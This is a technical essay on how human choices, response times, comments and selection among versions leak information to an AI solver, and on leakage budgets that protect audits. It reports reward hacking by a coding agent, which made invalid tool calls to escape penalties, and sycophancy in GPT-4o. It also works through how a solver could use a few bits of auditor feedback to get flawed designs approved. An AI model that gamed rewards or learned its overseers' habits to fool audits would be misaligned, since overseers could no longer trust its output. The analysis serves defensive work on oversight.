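Issa and colleagues prove that maximal leakage is always at least as large as mutual information and can be any number of times larger. The ratio grows as the answers get noisier. At a 45% error rate, an answer's mutual information is at most 0.007 bits, but its maximal leakage is 0.14 bits, about 19 times as much. As the error rate approaches 50%, mutual information shrinks with the square of the solver's advantage over a coin toss, while maximal leakage shrinks only in proportion to that advantage.

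Capacity measures how much someone could communicate through the channel with almost no errors, whereas maximal leakage counts any improvement in a guess, even if the guess remains unreliable. A solver that submits thousands of designs could benefit from guesses that are only slightly better than chance.

Leakage doesn't always grow with the number of noisy answers, because several answers may concern the same fact. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2016) treats repeated observations of one secret separately from observations of several secrets. At a 25% error rate, one answer about each of five unrelated preferences raises the chance of guessing all five from 3% to 24%, a factor of 1.5^5 ≈ 7.6. Five answers about a single preference raise the chance of guessing it from 50% to 90%, a factor of 1.8.

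### Large menus and noisy choosers

For choosers who follow the logit model, maximal leakage has a ceiling that no menu can exceed, however long it is. Let D be the largest difference in utility between any two layouts on the menu, under any goal. The chance P(i|g) that a panel with goal g picks layout i is highest when layout i is worth D more than every other layout. Its term in the logit formula, exp(βu_i), is then exp(βD) times each of the other k − 1 terms, so

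max_g P(i|g) ≤ exp(βD) / (exp(βD) + k − 1).

The formula for maximal leakage adds up k such terms, one for each layout:

L(G→C) ≤ log2 [ k exp(βD) / (exp(βD) + k − 1) ].

The two sides are equal if, for every layout, some goal puts it D above all the others. When k is small compared with exp(βD), the ceiling is close to log2 k. As k grows, the fraction in the brackets approaches exp(βD), so the ceiling levels off at

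log2 exp(βD) = βD / ln 2.

With βD = 3, people choose a layout at the top of the range over one at the bottom about 95% of the time. The last column of this table is calculated for the case where one layout is worth D more than each of the others, which are all worth the same, and the solver assigns each layout an equal probability of being the favourite.

| Layouts | Cap, log2 k | Ceiling on maximal leakage | Average information |
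| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.93 bits | 0.72 bits |
| 8 | 3 | 2.57 | 1.45 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 4.08 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 4.30 | 0.06 |
| no limit | no limit | 4.33 | 0 |

With 1,000 layouts, the panel picks its favourite only 2% of the time. That is about 20 times better than chance, so the leakage is over 4 bits. But a guess based on the pick is still wrong 98% of the time, so the average information is tiny. The solver can avoid this drop by dividing the 1,000 layouts into eight groups of 125 near-copies. If the panel likes one group and is indifferent among the rest, its pick again carries 1.45 bits on average.

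In *Beyond Epsilon*, Gonze, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) derive the same expression for the clerk's randomised response, with ε in place of βD. At ε = 1.1 and eight layouts, a report carries at most 0.15 bits on average but leaks 1.26 bits as measured by the chance of a correct guess. They also warn that ε measures only the worst case, so two methods with the same ε can leak different amounts on average.

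Logit noise also limits how much a single pick can reveal. With two layouts, no pick can raise the probability of any goal by more than a factor of exp(βD), which is 20 at βD = 3, or 4.3 bits. Getting 10 bits from a rare pick would require a βD of at least 6.9. In a long menu, the factor can approach exp(2βD), because each of the other layouts may be worth D less than the picked layout under one goal and D more under another. A single pick can then carry almost 8.7 bits at βD = 3.

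Unlike the log2 k cap, the ceiling of βD / ln 2 depends on the logit model and on an estimate of β. The model fits long menus less well, because nobody compares 1,000 layouts carefully. A panel that looks at only the first ten is making a much less noisy choice from a much shorter menu. The solver can also increase D by adding a layout that some panels would love and others would hate.

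## Information that reaches the solver outside the pick

So far the solver has learned about the panel only from its picks. In practice it may also receive the time of each pick, a written comment or a description of the next task, all of which can carry information about people. The same counting rule applies, so on average the solver learns at most the logarithm of the number of observations it can tell apart, whether or not anyone meant the differences as signals.

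Issa and colleagues prove that when the secret fully determines the observation, maximal leakage, one measure of how much the observation reveals, equals the logarithm of the number of possible observations. By this measure, an accidental signal can leak as much as a deliberate one with the same number of values.

Cursor's engineers accidentally gave Composer, the company's coding agent, a training signal through the examples they discarded. Composer calls tools, for example to read a file, and the engineers at first discarded any training example with an invalid call. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example brought no penalty.

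When the solver receives two signals, their numbers of possible values multiply, so their limits in bits add. Measuring each signal separately can miss what they reveal together. In the earlier example of two layouts listed in random order, neither the panel's answer ("the first one") nor the order alone reveals anything about the panel's goal, but together they can reveal a full bit. Issa and colleagues give a rule for adding separately calculated leakages, but it requires the two signals to be independent once the secret is known, and here they aren't. Counting combinations doesn't require that condition. Two answers and two orders make four combinations, so the limit is 2 bits.

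### Response time

If the panel picks from eight layouts and the log rounds its response time to one of 16 levels, the solver can receive 8 × 16 = 128 combinations of pick and time, so the cap rises from 3 bits to 7. A time stamp accurate to the millisecond has 14.4 million possible values over a four-hour meeting, so it raises the cap by almost 24 bits instead of 4.

Real response times carry far less than that, but they do carry something that picks leave out. People tend to choose quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when the options are close. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a standard model of this, in which evidence for one option or the other builds up until it reaches a threshold. If r is how much more the panel values layout A than layout B, then in suitable units

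chance of picking A = 1 / (1 + exp(−2r)),

average time = tanh(r) / r,

where tanh(r) is close to 1 once r is above about 2. The first line is the logit model again. Now compare a panel with r = 3 and a panel with r = 6. The first picks A 99.8% of the time and the second picks it almost always, so if the solver considers the two cases equally likely, the pick carries about 0.001 bits about which one it faces. But the second panel takes half as long on average.

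Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for simple reward models, the error in learning from choices alone grows exponentially with the strength of people's preferences, and that adding response times makes it grow much more slowly. Response times can also distinguish goals that choices can't. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), which uses the same kind of model, proves that a system learning from two-way choices alone can't adapt to every new person's preferences, and that adding response times removes the obstacle.

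These results rely on simulated or idealised response times. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) measured the effect in 31,854 real trials, in which 25 people judged which of two items was better on a scale the experimenter had set. The choice carried 0.33 bits about which item was better and 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap between the two. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the gap, less than a hundredth of the 4 bits that 16 levels allow. That figure covers only information about the gap, however, and the task tested perception rather than preference.

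Response time is a noisy signal partly because some people are slower than others. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by comparing times only among similar cases, such as one person's answers. In simulations, the method performed as well as a choice-only method with 61–83% of the data. Timing is therefore likely to be more useful to a solver that also knows who answered.

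Mouse and eye movements can also reveal preferences. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) found that people tended to spend more time on the AI response they liked. Removing the mouse data made its predictions worse than removing the eye-tracking data did, so a solver could learn from mouse movements without a camera.

Secure Shell (SSH), a protocol for controlling a remote computer, can leak information through timing. It encrypts what a user types but sends each keystroke immediately, so an eavesdropper can measure the gaps between keystrokes. The gaps hint at which keys were pressed because people type some pairs, such as "ka", noticeably faster than others, such as "9k". Issa and colleagues cite an attack by Zhang and Wang that used keystroke timing to shrink the search for a password by a factor of at least 250, or about 8 bits. OpenSSH, a widely used version of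 SSH, can now send keystrokes at fixed intervals and add fake ones, but a notice on Openwall (2024) describes a bug that broke an older timing defence.

### Comments and edits

If the form has a comment box, the panel might write 30 words to explain its pick. Such a comment would hold about 170 bits, as many as 57 picks from menus of eight. This assumes about 170 characters, counting spaces, and 1 bit per character, the working figure that *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) adopts. Shannon estimated in 1951 that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, because a reader can guess most letters from the ones before. His range gives 102 to 221 bits for the comment. The highest estimate in *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009), 1.77 bits per character, gives about 300.

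In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) repeated Shannon's guessing game with language models in place of people. Their estimates of bits per character were within Shannon's range when the models had 100 characters of context. The estimates kept falling slowly as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, so a long document carries fewer bits per character than a short comment.

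These are all averages for ordinary English. A guaranteed limit has to count every comment the box accepts. Scheibner and colleagues allowed 93 different characters, so there are 93^170 possible 170-character comments, and each can carry at most about 1,112 bits.

Some of the information in a comment is about its wording, since the panel could express the same wish in many ways. A solver that knew no English would understand little of the comment at first, but with enough comments it could start to learn the language and, through it, much about what people notice and care about.

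Edits can also give the solver a lot of information. When the panel picks layout five, the solver learns only which of its own layouts the panel chose, but an edited layout contains something the panel added. If the panel can move any one of 50 stations to any of 200 sites, there are 10,000 possible edits, so a single edit carries up to 13.3 bits.

A solver can also learn to ask for comments. Composer at one point avoided risky edits by asking users clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues changed the reward to stop the model from editing less and less. The same habit would cause another problem in a solver meant to know little about people, because each question invites a typed answer, which can give the solver information beyond the pick.

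### What the task reveals before the first menu

Somebody has to describe the task before the solver can offer any layouts, and that description can reveal information about people. Kumar and Garrabrant discuss this in *Thoughts on Human Models* under "implicit human models". A transit system is for people to use, so it is hard to specify one without revealing something about them. Even abstract puzzles contain information about whoever designed them, especially if the designer adapted them from a human problem.

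If B is the task description, or brief, and T is the transcript of menus and picks, then

I(G;B,T) = I(G;B) + I(G;T|B).

The limit of n log2 k applies only to the second term, and the first can be much larger. A 500-word brief has about 2,850 characters, so at 1 bit per character it holds up to 2,850 bits, while ten picks from menus of eight carry at most 30. Much of the brief's information concerns soil and budgets, but a line such as "no one should walk more than 400 metres" is a direct statement about people.

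Replacing the prose with a formula reduces the information that reaches the solver outside the pick but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the engineers score each layout on cost, speed, walking distance and noise, and give each criterion a whole-number weight from 0 to 10. There are 11^4 = 14,641 possible sets of weights, so their choice of weights carries up to 13.8 bits about what they consider important.

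The data that come with the task give the solver more information about people's goals. Street maps and travel times record where people chose to live and how they get around. Kumar and Garrabrant point to research by Shah and colleagues on using information about human preferences that is implicit in the world.

### Choosing between versions of the system

Suppose the engineers build four versions of the solver, audit a few layouts from each, and keep the version whose layouts they like best. If that version draws tidy maps, the solver now favours tidy maps, even though nobody has sent it a pick. Choosing among r versions can pass on up to log2 r bits, so choosing among four can pass on up to 2 bits. Deleting the solver's logs doesn't remove this information, because it lies in which version the engineers kept.

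Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation. They consider it weaker than in-loop optimisation, in which a system uses a human model while it searches for a design, because in-loop optimisation happens more often. A solver with a good model of the panel could test a million layouts against it before submitting one, whereas each choice between versions requires people to do an audit.

Mao and colleagues prove that training with random rewards follows the same path whichever answers the verifier marks as correct, provided that the verifier affects neither the training inputs nor any decision during training. The proof doesn't cover earlier choices that someone made using correct answers. The makers of the transit solver likewise have to count earlier rounds of selection, since five rounds of choosing among four versions can pass on 10 bits of information.

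Sometimes r isn't fixed, because the engineers keep building versions until one passes. If each version independently has a 10% chance of passing, the number of versions they build has an entropy of H(0.1)/0.1 ≈ 4.7 bits. This limits the average information, even though the number of versions has no upper limit.

These figures assume that the engineers only pick from the options. If they also rewrite the solver after an audit, their changes can convey as much information as a written comment. For example, an engineer who adds a rule against crossing lines on the map puts a fact about the panel's taste directly into the system.

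### Shared logs and later training

Suppose 1,000 cities each use their own copy of the solver, and each city's panel makes ten picks from menus of eight options. A copy that receives only its own panel's picks gets at most 30 bits. If the copies share their logs, they have one transcript of 10,000 picks, which can carry up to 30,000 bits about the panels as a group.

Pooling is most useful for learning tastes that the panels share. If five copies each receive one noisy pick about tidy maps, they can combine those picks as a single solver can combine five answers about one preference. A new copy with access to the shared log can then offer tidy maps to a panel that has never made a pick.

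Copies that share training updates pool their picks in the same way, even if they never exchange logs. Cursor's Tab model handles over 400 million requests a day. If each accept-or-reject response carried at most one bit, the total would be about 400 million bits, or 50 megabytes, a day. The real figure is lower because many requests produce no suggestion and many responses are predictable. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain write that releasing a new version of Tab and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

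A solver can receive different information during a session than it later receives in training. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain mention a 2022 finding that GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, used a separate filter to decide whether to show a suggestion. One of the filter's 11 inputs was whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, so a user's response could affect whether the next one was shown in the same session, without any retraining.

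Composer's developers, by contrast, track whether the agent's edits remain in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. Some of this evidence appears only after the agent finishes the edit. If the developers train on these records, a later version can learn from events that no earlier session included.

The transit solver therefore needs two counts of the information it receives, one for each session and one for training. An interface may send the solver only the number of the chosen layout while a server stores the panel's comments and response times. The session count is then 3 bits per pick, but if engineers train the next version on the full server log, the training count includes everything in the log. Clearing the solver's memory between cities stops it from carrying over what it learned in sessions, but doesn't affect what it learns through training.

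### Which routes an interface can close

An interface between the panel and the solver can block anything that has to pass through it. It can withhold comments and edits, drop mouse movements, and deliver every pick at a fixed time. It can do the same for the training log if the engineers let it control what the log stores.

Restricting feedback to the pick can't block the task description, which the solver needs, or control which version of the solver the engineers keep. It also can't remove what the solver already knows about people from its original training data. The people who run copies of the solver decide whether those copies share logs or updates.

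A solver that is not told the panel's pick can still learn it from other information. For example, if the city builds the chosen layout and the engineers later give the solver an updated street map, the map shows which layout the panel picked. The map also shows any changes the city made during construction, which the pick could not have revealed.

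## How much a few bits can change

Ten picks from menus of eight carry at most 30 bits on average, which is less than a computer uses to store a four-letter word. Even such a small leak could do a lot of harm, because the number of bits a system learns can be a very poor guide to what it can then do.

### Wentworth's conjecture

In 2023, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth conjectured that observing N bits of information allows a system at most N more bits of optimisation. To measure optimisation, he imagined giving the system a random target and letting it act, then having an onlooker try to work out the target from the outcome alone. The bits of optimisation are the most information that the outcome can carry about the target, which increases with the system's control over the outcome. A system that can produce any of eight outcomes on request has 3 bits of optimisation, and one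 whose actions make no difference has none.

Wentworth's first example fits the conjecture. The system chooses an action, 0 or 1, and a fair coin toss sets a hidden bit to 0 or 1. The outcome is the XOR of the action and the hidden bit, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. A system that can't see the hidden bit gets each outcome half the time whatever it does, so it has 0 bits of control. A system that sees the hidden bit can copy it to get 0 or reverse it to get 1, so observing one bit adds one bit of control.

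The transit solver could be in the same position. If half of all panels accept only tidy maps and the other half accept only sprawling ones, a solver with no information about its panel gets approval half the time with either style. Finding out which kind of panel it has could raise that to every time.

A counterexample that grew out of suggestions by Yair Halberstadt soon refuted the conjecture. A system sends a million-bit message through a channel that requires a 50-bit password. If the system supplies the right password, the message comes out at the other end. If not, only a zero comes out. A system that has to guess the password succeeds once in 2^50 attempts, so the amount it gets through is on average

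1,000,000 / 2^50 ≈ 0.0000000009 bits.

A system that has seen the 50-bit password gets all million bits through, so observing those 50 bits adds almost exactly a million bits of control.

Even a single bit can add a great deal. If the password is one bit long, a system that guesses it gets 500,000 bits through on average, while a system that knows it gets a million through.

A limit like Wentworth's does hold if control means making an outcome predictable. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, measured control by how much a controller lowers the entropy of a physical system. They proved that

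entropy removed with observation ≤ most entropy removable without it + information observed.

The password example doesn't break this rule, because a system without the password can already make the output almost perfectly predictable. Whatever it sends, a zero will almost certainly come out. The password adds very little predictability, but it lets the system choose the output from an enormous number of messages. Similarly, if the panel always rejects a transit solver's layouts, the solver's effect on the city is predictable because it has no effect.

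A layout may run to hundreds of pages, and the city builds all of it if the panel accepts and none of it if the panel refuses. The solver can fill those pages without information from picks, so it only needs to learn what will get a layout approved.

### What b bits can do to a payoff

Approval differs from a 50-bit password in one important way, which is that a solver with no knowledge of the panel already has a fair chance of getting it. This matters because the limit that survives Wentworth's counterexample is a multiplier. If the maximal leakage of a pick is b bits, then for any payoff that is never negative,

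best expected payoff after the pick ≤ 2^b × best expected payoff before it.

The proof resembles the one for guessing a secret. Let w(g,a) be the solver's payoff if the panel's goal is g and the solver takes action a. Before the pick, the best it can expect is

V = max_a Σ_g P(g) w(g,a).

After seeing pick c, it can choose a different action for each pick, so its average payoff is

Σ_c max_a Σ_g P(g) P(c|g) w(g,a).

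Now replace each P(c|g) with the largest value it takes under any goal. Since no payoff is negative, this can't lower the total. The new factor is the same for every goal, so it comes out of the inner sum, leaving

Σ_c [max_g P(c|g)] × V = 2^b V.

Issa and colleagues report this limit for payoffs between 0 and 1. Saeidian and colleagues point out that dividing other payoffs by the largest possible payoff brings them into that range without changing the ratio. The password example reaches the limit exactly, because knowing 50 bits multiplies the expected amount of message by 2^50.

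The limit shows how little a solver needs to learn to spoil an audit. Suppose, as before, that auditors approve two in ten bad layouts from a solver that knows only about transit, and eight in ten from one that knows their tastes. The second rate is 4 times the first, or 2^2. If two in ten is the best the solver can do without knowing the auditors, it needs a leak of at least 2 bits to reach eight in ten.

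One pick from a menu of four can supply those 2 bits. Suppose the auditors have one of five equally likely tastes and will approve a bad layout only if it suits their taste. A solver that guesses the taste gets a bad layout approved one time in five. If it first shows the auditors four layouts, each suited to a different taste, auditors with the fifth taste pick the first layout. The solver then designs a bad layout to suit the same taste as the layout they picked, and this one is approved four times in five. If half of the solver's layouts are good and auditors approve nine in ten of those, the pick lowers the chance that an approved layout is good from 82% to 53%.

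Issa and colleagues also limit the increase in the chance of a correct guess, which can't exceed 1 − 2^−b. The same is true of any payoff between 0 and 1, including the chance of winning approval:

| Maximal leakage | Largest factor | Largest rise in a chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 bits | 1.07 | 7 percentage points |
| 1 bit | 2 | 50 |
| 3 bits | 8 | 87.5 |
| 30 bits | about 1.07 billion | almost 100 |

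By this standard, a tenth of a bit is a small leak and 3 bits is a large one.

The factor of 2^b doesn't apply directly when the solver can lose something. If approval is worth 1 and rejection costs 1, a solver with a 50% chance of approval expects 0. One bit can raise that to 1, and no multiple of 0 equals 1. The remedy is to add a constant m that makes the worst payoff zero, apply the limit, and subtract m again:

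payoff after ≤ 2^b (V + m) − m.

With V = 0, m = 1 and b = 1, this gives a maximum of 1, which the solver reaches.

As with guesses, these guarantees need a limit on maximal leakage. A limit on average bits isn't enough.

### Sixteen runs with random rewards

The password channel is an artificial example, but a few bits can also make a large difference in real training. Mao and colleagues ran one of their random-reward experiments on a checkpoint, or saved intermediate version, of the open language model OLMo-2. They trained it 16 separate times on 500 arithmetic word problems. Each problem came with four answers that an earlier checkpoint had written, and a coin toss decided whether each answer got a reward. Training made the rewarded answers more likely and the unrewarded ones less likely.

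Before this training, the checkpoint solved 13.5% of 200 new problems. Afterwards, six runs scored higher, one scored the same and nine scored lower. The best run reached 80%, the next two about 44%, and the worst 1.5%. The mean gain was 4.5 percentage points, nearly all of it from the best run. The other fifteen averaged 13.9%.

Someone who keeps the best of 16 runs passes on at most log2 16 = 4 bits, by the same counting rule as for a pick. Keeping the best run instead of a random one raises the expected score from 18% to 80%, a factor of about 4.4. A choice worth 4 bits can raise it by a factor of at most 16. Luck on the test can't explain the 80%, because with 200 problems the margin of error is only about six points either way.

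Finding the best run takes far more information than the choice contains. With 16 runs of 200 answers each, a researcher has to mark 3,200 answers to find the best one. If the researcher then keeps that run and discards the marks, only the run's number, from 1 to 16, affects what happens next.

Four bits are far too few to contain the rules of arithmetic, so the checkpoint must already have held most of the knowledge it needed. One sequence of coin tosses happened to make that knowledge easier to use. Mao and colleagues gave the same answers and coin tosses to a slightly earlier checkpoint, from just before OLMo-2 began training on more task-focused material. Choosing the best of its 16 runs also takes up to 4 bits, but this raised the score only from 2.5% to 9.5%.

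The comparison between the two checkpoints, however, depends on the marking rule. The models sometimes answered a problem and then invented another one, and the main rule could wrongly take a number from the invented problem as the answer. Mao and colleagues also tried a rule that ignored everything after the model began a new question. Under that rule, the earlier checkpoint fell from 41.5% to an average of 28.8%, while the later one rose from 14.5% to an average of 38.4%. They had not validated this rule, but the results suggest that some of the changes were in how the models presented their answers rather than in how well they could calculate.

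The experiment is good evidence about selection. The effect of a choice worth a few bits depends on how much the candidates differ. Mao and colleagues note that a single bit can separate a perfect candidate from a poor one, so the effect can be large when candidates differ widely, but it is almost nothing when they are nearly identical.

This result is not evidence about human goals, because the choice of run depended on correct answers to arithmetic problems, not on whether people liked the run. If engineers built 16 versions of the transit solver and kept the one whose maps they liked best, the effect would depend on how much the versions differed in their ability to please people. Mao and colleagues didn't measure anything like that.

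### What the solver already knows

A solver that has learned a lot about people in general may need only a few bits to work out what a particular panel wants. The panel with ten yes-or-no preferences has 1,024 possible profiles. A solver trained only on formal problems assigns them all equal probability. Another solver, trained on human writing, has learned which preferences usually go together and has narrowed the list to four equally likely profiles. Each is then shown one of the panel's picks, from a menu of four options that divides its list evenly. The pick gives each solver 2 bits and makes it four times as likely to guess the profile. The first solver's chance rises from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 256, while the second's rises from 1 in 4 to certainty.

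The number of bits can even be misleading. A solver that can already predict everything the panel will do learns 0 bits from the panel's picks, yet the panel can't audit it independently.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues used correct answers to decide the rewards and found that the effect of this feedback depended heavily on how far a model's training had progressed. An OLMo-2 checkpoint that had seen 34 billion tokens, or pieces of text, gained 0.4 points on average. It had hardly any ability for the feedback to bring out. A checkpoint that had seen 3.9 trillion tokens gained 79.5 points from a start of 2.5%. Some of this gain probably came from presenting answers properly, since the same checkpoint scored 41.5% under the other marking rule.

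A short instruction can determine whether training substantially changes a model's performance. Mao and colleagues took a checkpoint that solved 20.5% of the arithmetic problems and trained it with random rewards on prompts made of random tokens. In half of the runs, the prompts also included an instruction of about 100 characters to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and mark the final answer. Accuracy changed by more than ten percentage points in 16 of the 32 runs with the instruction and in none of the 32 without it. The best run reached 68.5%, but more of the large changes were losses than gains, so the instruction didn't reliably improve the model.

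Training on human feedback may have worked with so little data for a similar reason. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) wrote in *RLHF and IIA* that language models learn from trillions of bytes of web text, and that fewer than 100,000 bits of human feedback then made them much more useful and safe. A text file of about 2,000 words is 100,000 bits. They made this remark in their introduction and did not test it. The figure appears to count only people's choices, not the text of the prompts and answers they compared.

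One experiment tested what happens when a system misinterprets a choice. People compared answers from GPT-3.5, which were usually concise, with answers from GPT-4, which were usually more informative. When each menu had one answer from each model and most people preferred GPT-4's, a standard reward model correctly scored GPT-4's answers higher. When the menu had one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, the reward model could score GPT-3.5's higher, even though a large majority still preferred GPT-4's.

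Suppose that 70% of people want an informative answer and 30% want a concise one. The 70% split their picks among three similar informative answers, which get about 23% each, while the only concise answer gets the full 30%. The reward model is fitted as if adding an option took picks from all the others in proportion, even when it resembles only some of them, so it scores the concise answer highest. A pick from four answers can carry more information than a pick from two, but that doesn't help if the system misinterprets the picks.

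The transit solver might be even worse at interpreting picks if it has learned only from formal problems. Nothing in its training would suggest that people like tidy maps, and the answer "layout five" doesn't include a reason. But it can still look for patterns. Suppose it can calculate 1,000 features of each layout, such as the length of track and the number of line crossings on the map, and the panel always picks the layout that scores best on one of them. Identifying that feature takes log2 1,000 ≈ 10 bits, so as few as four picks from menus of eight could be enough. The solver could then predict the panel's choices without any information about what a person is or why anyone would care about crossings.

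This works only if the right feature is on the solver's list. If the panel likes layouts that resemble the city's coat of arms, a solver that has never seen the coat of arms may find no pattern. Ignorance about people therefore delays learning less when their tastes are simple, as a taste for tidy maps is.

### Information a solver can use

Mutual information measures what an ideal reasoner could learn with unlimited time and computing power. A real solver may be unable to extract some of it. Mao and colleagues illustrate this with a mathematical problem with exactly one correct answer. The question determines the answer, so someone who has read it has no uncertainty left in Shannon's sense, but may still be unable to solve the problem.

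Usable information, also called predictive V-information, takes this into account. V is the set of predictors that the solver can actually run. If G is the panel's goal and C is its pick, the usable information is

I_V(C→G) = H_V(G) − H_V(G|C).

Here H_V(G) is the lowest average of log2(1/q) that any predictor in V can achieve without seeing the pick, where q is the probability the predictor gives to the true goal. H_V(G|C) is the lowest average that any predictor in V can achieve after seeing the pick. If V contains every possible predictor, the formula gives ordinary mutual information.

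Suppose the solver thinks the panel is equally likely to like tidy maps or not, and a pick reveals the answer with certainty. The mutual information is 1 bit. If every predictor in V uses only travel times, which are unrelated to tidiness, the predictions stay at 50% and the usable information is 0. Once the solver learns to count crossings, the same pick may provide 1 bit of usable information.

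Further analysis of a fixed record can't increase its mutual information with the panel's goal, but it can increase the usable information. Suppose the engineers encrypt the panel's written comments with a public key and store them where the solver can read the encrypted text. An ideal reasoner could recover every comment, because only one message fits each encrypted text. A solver that can't break the encryption learns practically nothing from them. If a later version can break it, the unchanged log becomes informative.

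Usable information helps explain why the same leak affects two solvers differently, but it is a risky basis for a guarantee because it depends on what the solver can compute. Engineers would have to forecast that for as long as they keep the records. The log2 k cap needs no such forecast, and it also limits usable information if V includes a predictor that reports the solver's original beliefs.

### Thumbs-up clicks and GPT-4o

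A thumbs-up or thumbs-down carries at most one bit, or 1.58 bits if the system also records when a user clicks neither. OpenAI added a reward based on these clicks in the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later added that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

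That account also lists other causes. The same update changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In some cases, the model's memory of a user made the problem worse, though the company had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy in general. OpenAI also did not test for sycophancy before launch, which helps explain why the problem reached users.

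The case shows that simple clicks can help push a model towards pleasing people. It doesn't show that a few clicks are enough, because OpenAI didn't publish how many it used, and ChatGPT's users can supply a great many. Each click also referred to a conversation, so the training combined the click with text that already contained a lot of information about the user.

GPT-4o had already learned how to flatter people from a vast amount of human writing, which probably made the shift easier, since the new rewards only had to make flattery more frequent. The first remedy was also small. On the Sunday after the launch, OpenAI edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before a conversation. This reduced much of the harm before the company restored the older version of the model.

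## Running acceptance and rejection on a leakage budget

Engineers who can't stop a solver from learning through picks can still decide in advance how much it may learn. A leakage budget is a limit on the total bits that picks and rejections may carry to the solver. To set one, the engineers choose an acceptable risk of a failed audit and calculate how many bits that risk allows.

### The guarantee for reused test data

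The method comes from statistics. A researcher who builds a predictive model sets aside some data, called the holdout set, to test it. If the researcher tests many models on the same holdout set and adjusts each one based on the last result, the models start to fit the quirks of that set. Their scores then overstate how well they would do on new data.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, prove a limit on this effect. Let S be the holdout set, drawn at random, and let y be a transcript of the feedback that the researcher might receive. For each y, let R(y) be the collection of holdout sets on which the researcher's next step would go wrong, for example by making a bad model look good. Suppose that for every transcript fixed in advance,

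P(S is in R(y)) ≤ p.

The real transcript Y isn't fixed in advance, because it depends on S. But if the feedback is at most b bits long, there are at most 2^b possible transcripts. The next step can go wrong only if S is in R(y) for at least one of them. The chance that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their separate chances, a rule called the union bound. Therefore

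P(S is in R(Y)) ≤ Σ P(S is in R(y)) ≤ 2^b p,

where the sum runs over all possible transcripts. The proof assumes nothing about how the researcher uses the feedback. If the researcher also tosses coins, the argument holds for every outcome of the tosses.

As with guessing a secret, limiting the average number of bits would not be enough here. Dwork and colleagues point out that mutual information of b bits can leave a failure probability as high as b / (2 log2(1/p)), which is 25% when p is one in a million and b is 10. If there are instead only 2^10 possible transcripts, the failure probability for the same p is at most about 0.1%.

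### From test data to auditors

Dwork and colleagues write about data, so using their theorem for human audits is an application of it. Let S stand for the auditors' habits, meaning everything about how they judge layouts, including which flaws they miss. A step goes wrong when the auditors approve a flawed layout. If any flawed layout designed without feedback from auditors passes with probability at most p, then after b bits of feedback the chance that the solver's next layout is flawed and passes is at most 2^b p. With p at one in a million:

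| Accept-or-reject rounds so far | Limit on the chance that a flawed layout passes next |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 0.003% |
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 3.3% |
| 19 | 52% |
| 20 | no guarantee, since the formula exceeds 100% |

The same proof applies, but p is harder to justify. A statistician can calculate it, because holdout data are random draws from a population. For auditors, p is a judgement about how likely people are to miss the flaws in a layout whose designer knew nothing about their habits. It has to hold for the most misleading layout the solver could produce by luck or general skill. In the earlier example, auditors approved two in ten bad layouts from a solver that knew only about transit. With p at 20%, the limit is 80% after two rounds, and after a third there is no guarantee.

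Extra checks can lower p. If six auditors must all approve a layout, and each independently misses a flaw one time in ten, then p is 0.1^6, or one in a million. But people with the same training tend to miss the same things, so the true figure is probably higher.

Replacing the auditors helps less than replacing test data does in statistics. The textbook remedy for reused data is a fresh sample for every test, which *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes as usually costly and often impractical. Fresh samples work because statisticians want the researcher to learn about the population and object only when a model fits the quirks of one sample. The transit solver's makers don't want the solver to learn about the population either, because tastes learned from one panel can carry over to the next. S therefore has to include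 the habits that people share, and feedback from every panel counts against the same budget.

### Why rare rejections cost less

Charging one bit for every accept-or-reject round is wasteful if rejections are rare. Dwork and colleagues' algorithm SparseValidate sets one limit on the number of checks and another on the number of failures, and it stops when either runs out. Suppose the auditors will judge up to 100 layouts but stop after a second rejection. The transcript then depends only on which rounds ended in a rejection:

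- with no rejections, there is 1 possible transcript;
- with one rejection, there are 100;
- with two rejections, there are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950.

If people can reject at most two options in 100 rounds, there are 5,051 possible transcripts, which carry at most 12.3 bits, compared with 100 bits when rejections are unrestricted. With p at one in a million, multiplying p by the number of transcripts gives a limit of about 0.5% for the next audit. Allowing a third rejection would raise the limit to 17%, and allowing a fourth would leave no guarantee because the limit would exceed 100%.

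The auditors have to enforce the stop rather than rely on an expected rejection rate of 2%, because the solver could submit layouts it expects to fail in order to find out what the auditors object to. Explaining rejections also uses up the leakage budget. If the auditors tick one of ten reasons for each rejection, there are 496,001 possible transcripts of the 100 rounds, and the limit rises from 0.5% to 50%.

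When most proposals fail, engineers can cap acceptances instead. *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (2026) does this for coding agents that keep an update only if it passes a reused set of tests. Only accepted updates change the agent, so capping them limits how many different states it can reach. The paper uses that limit to calculate how large the test set must be for a given tolerance.

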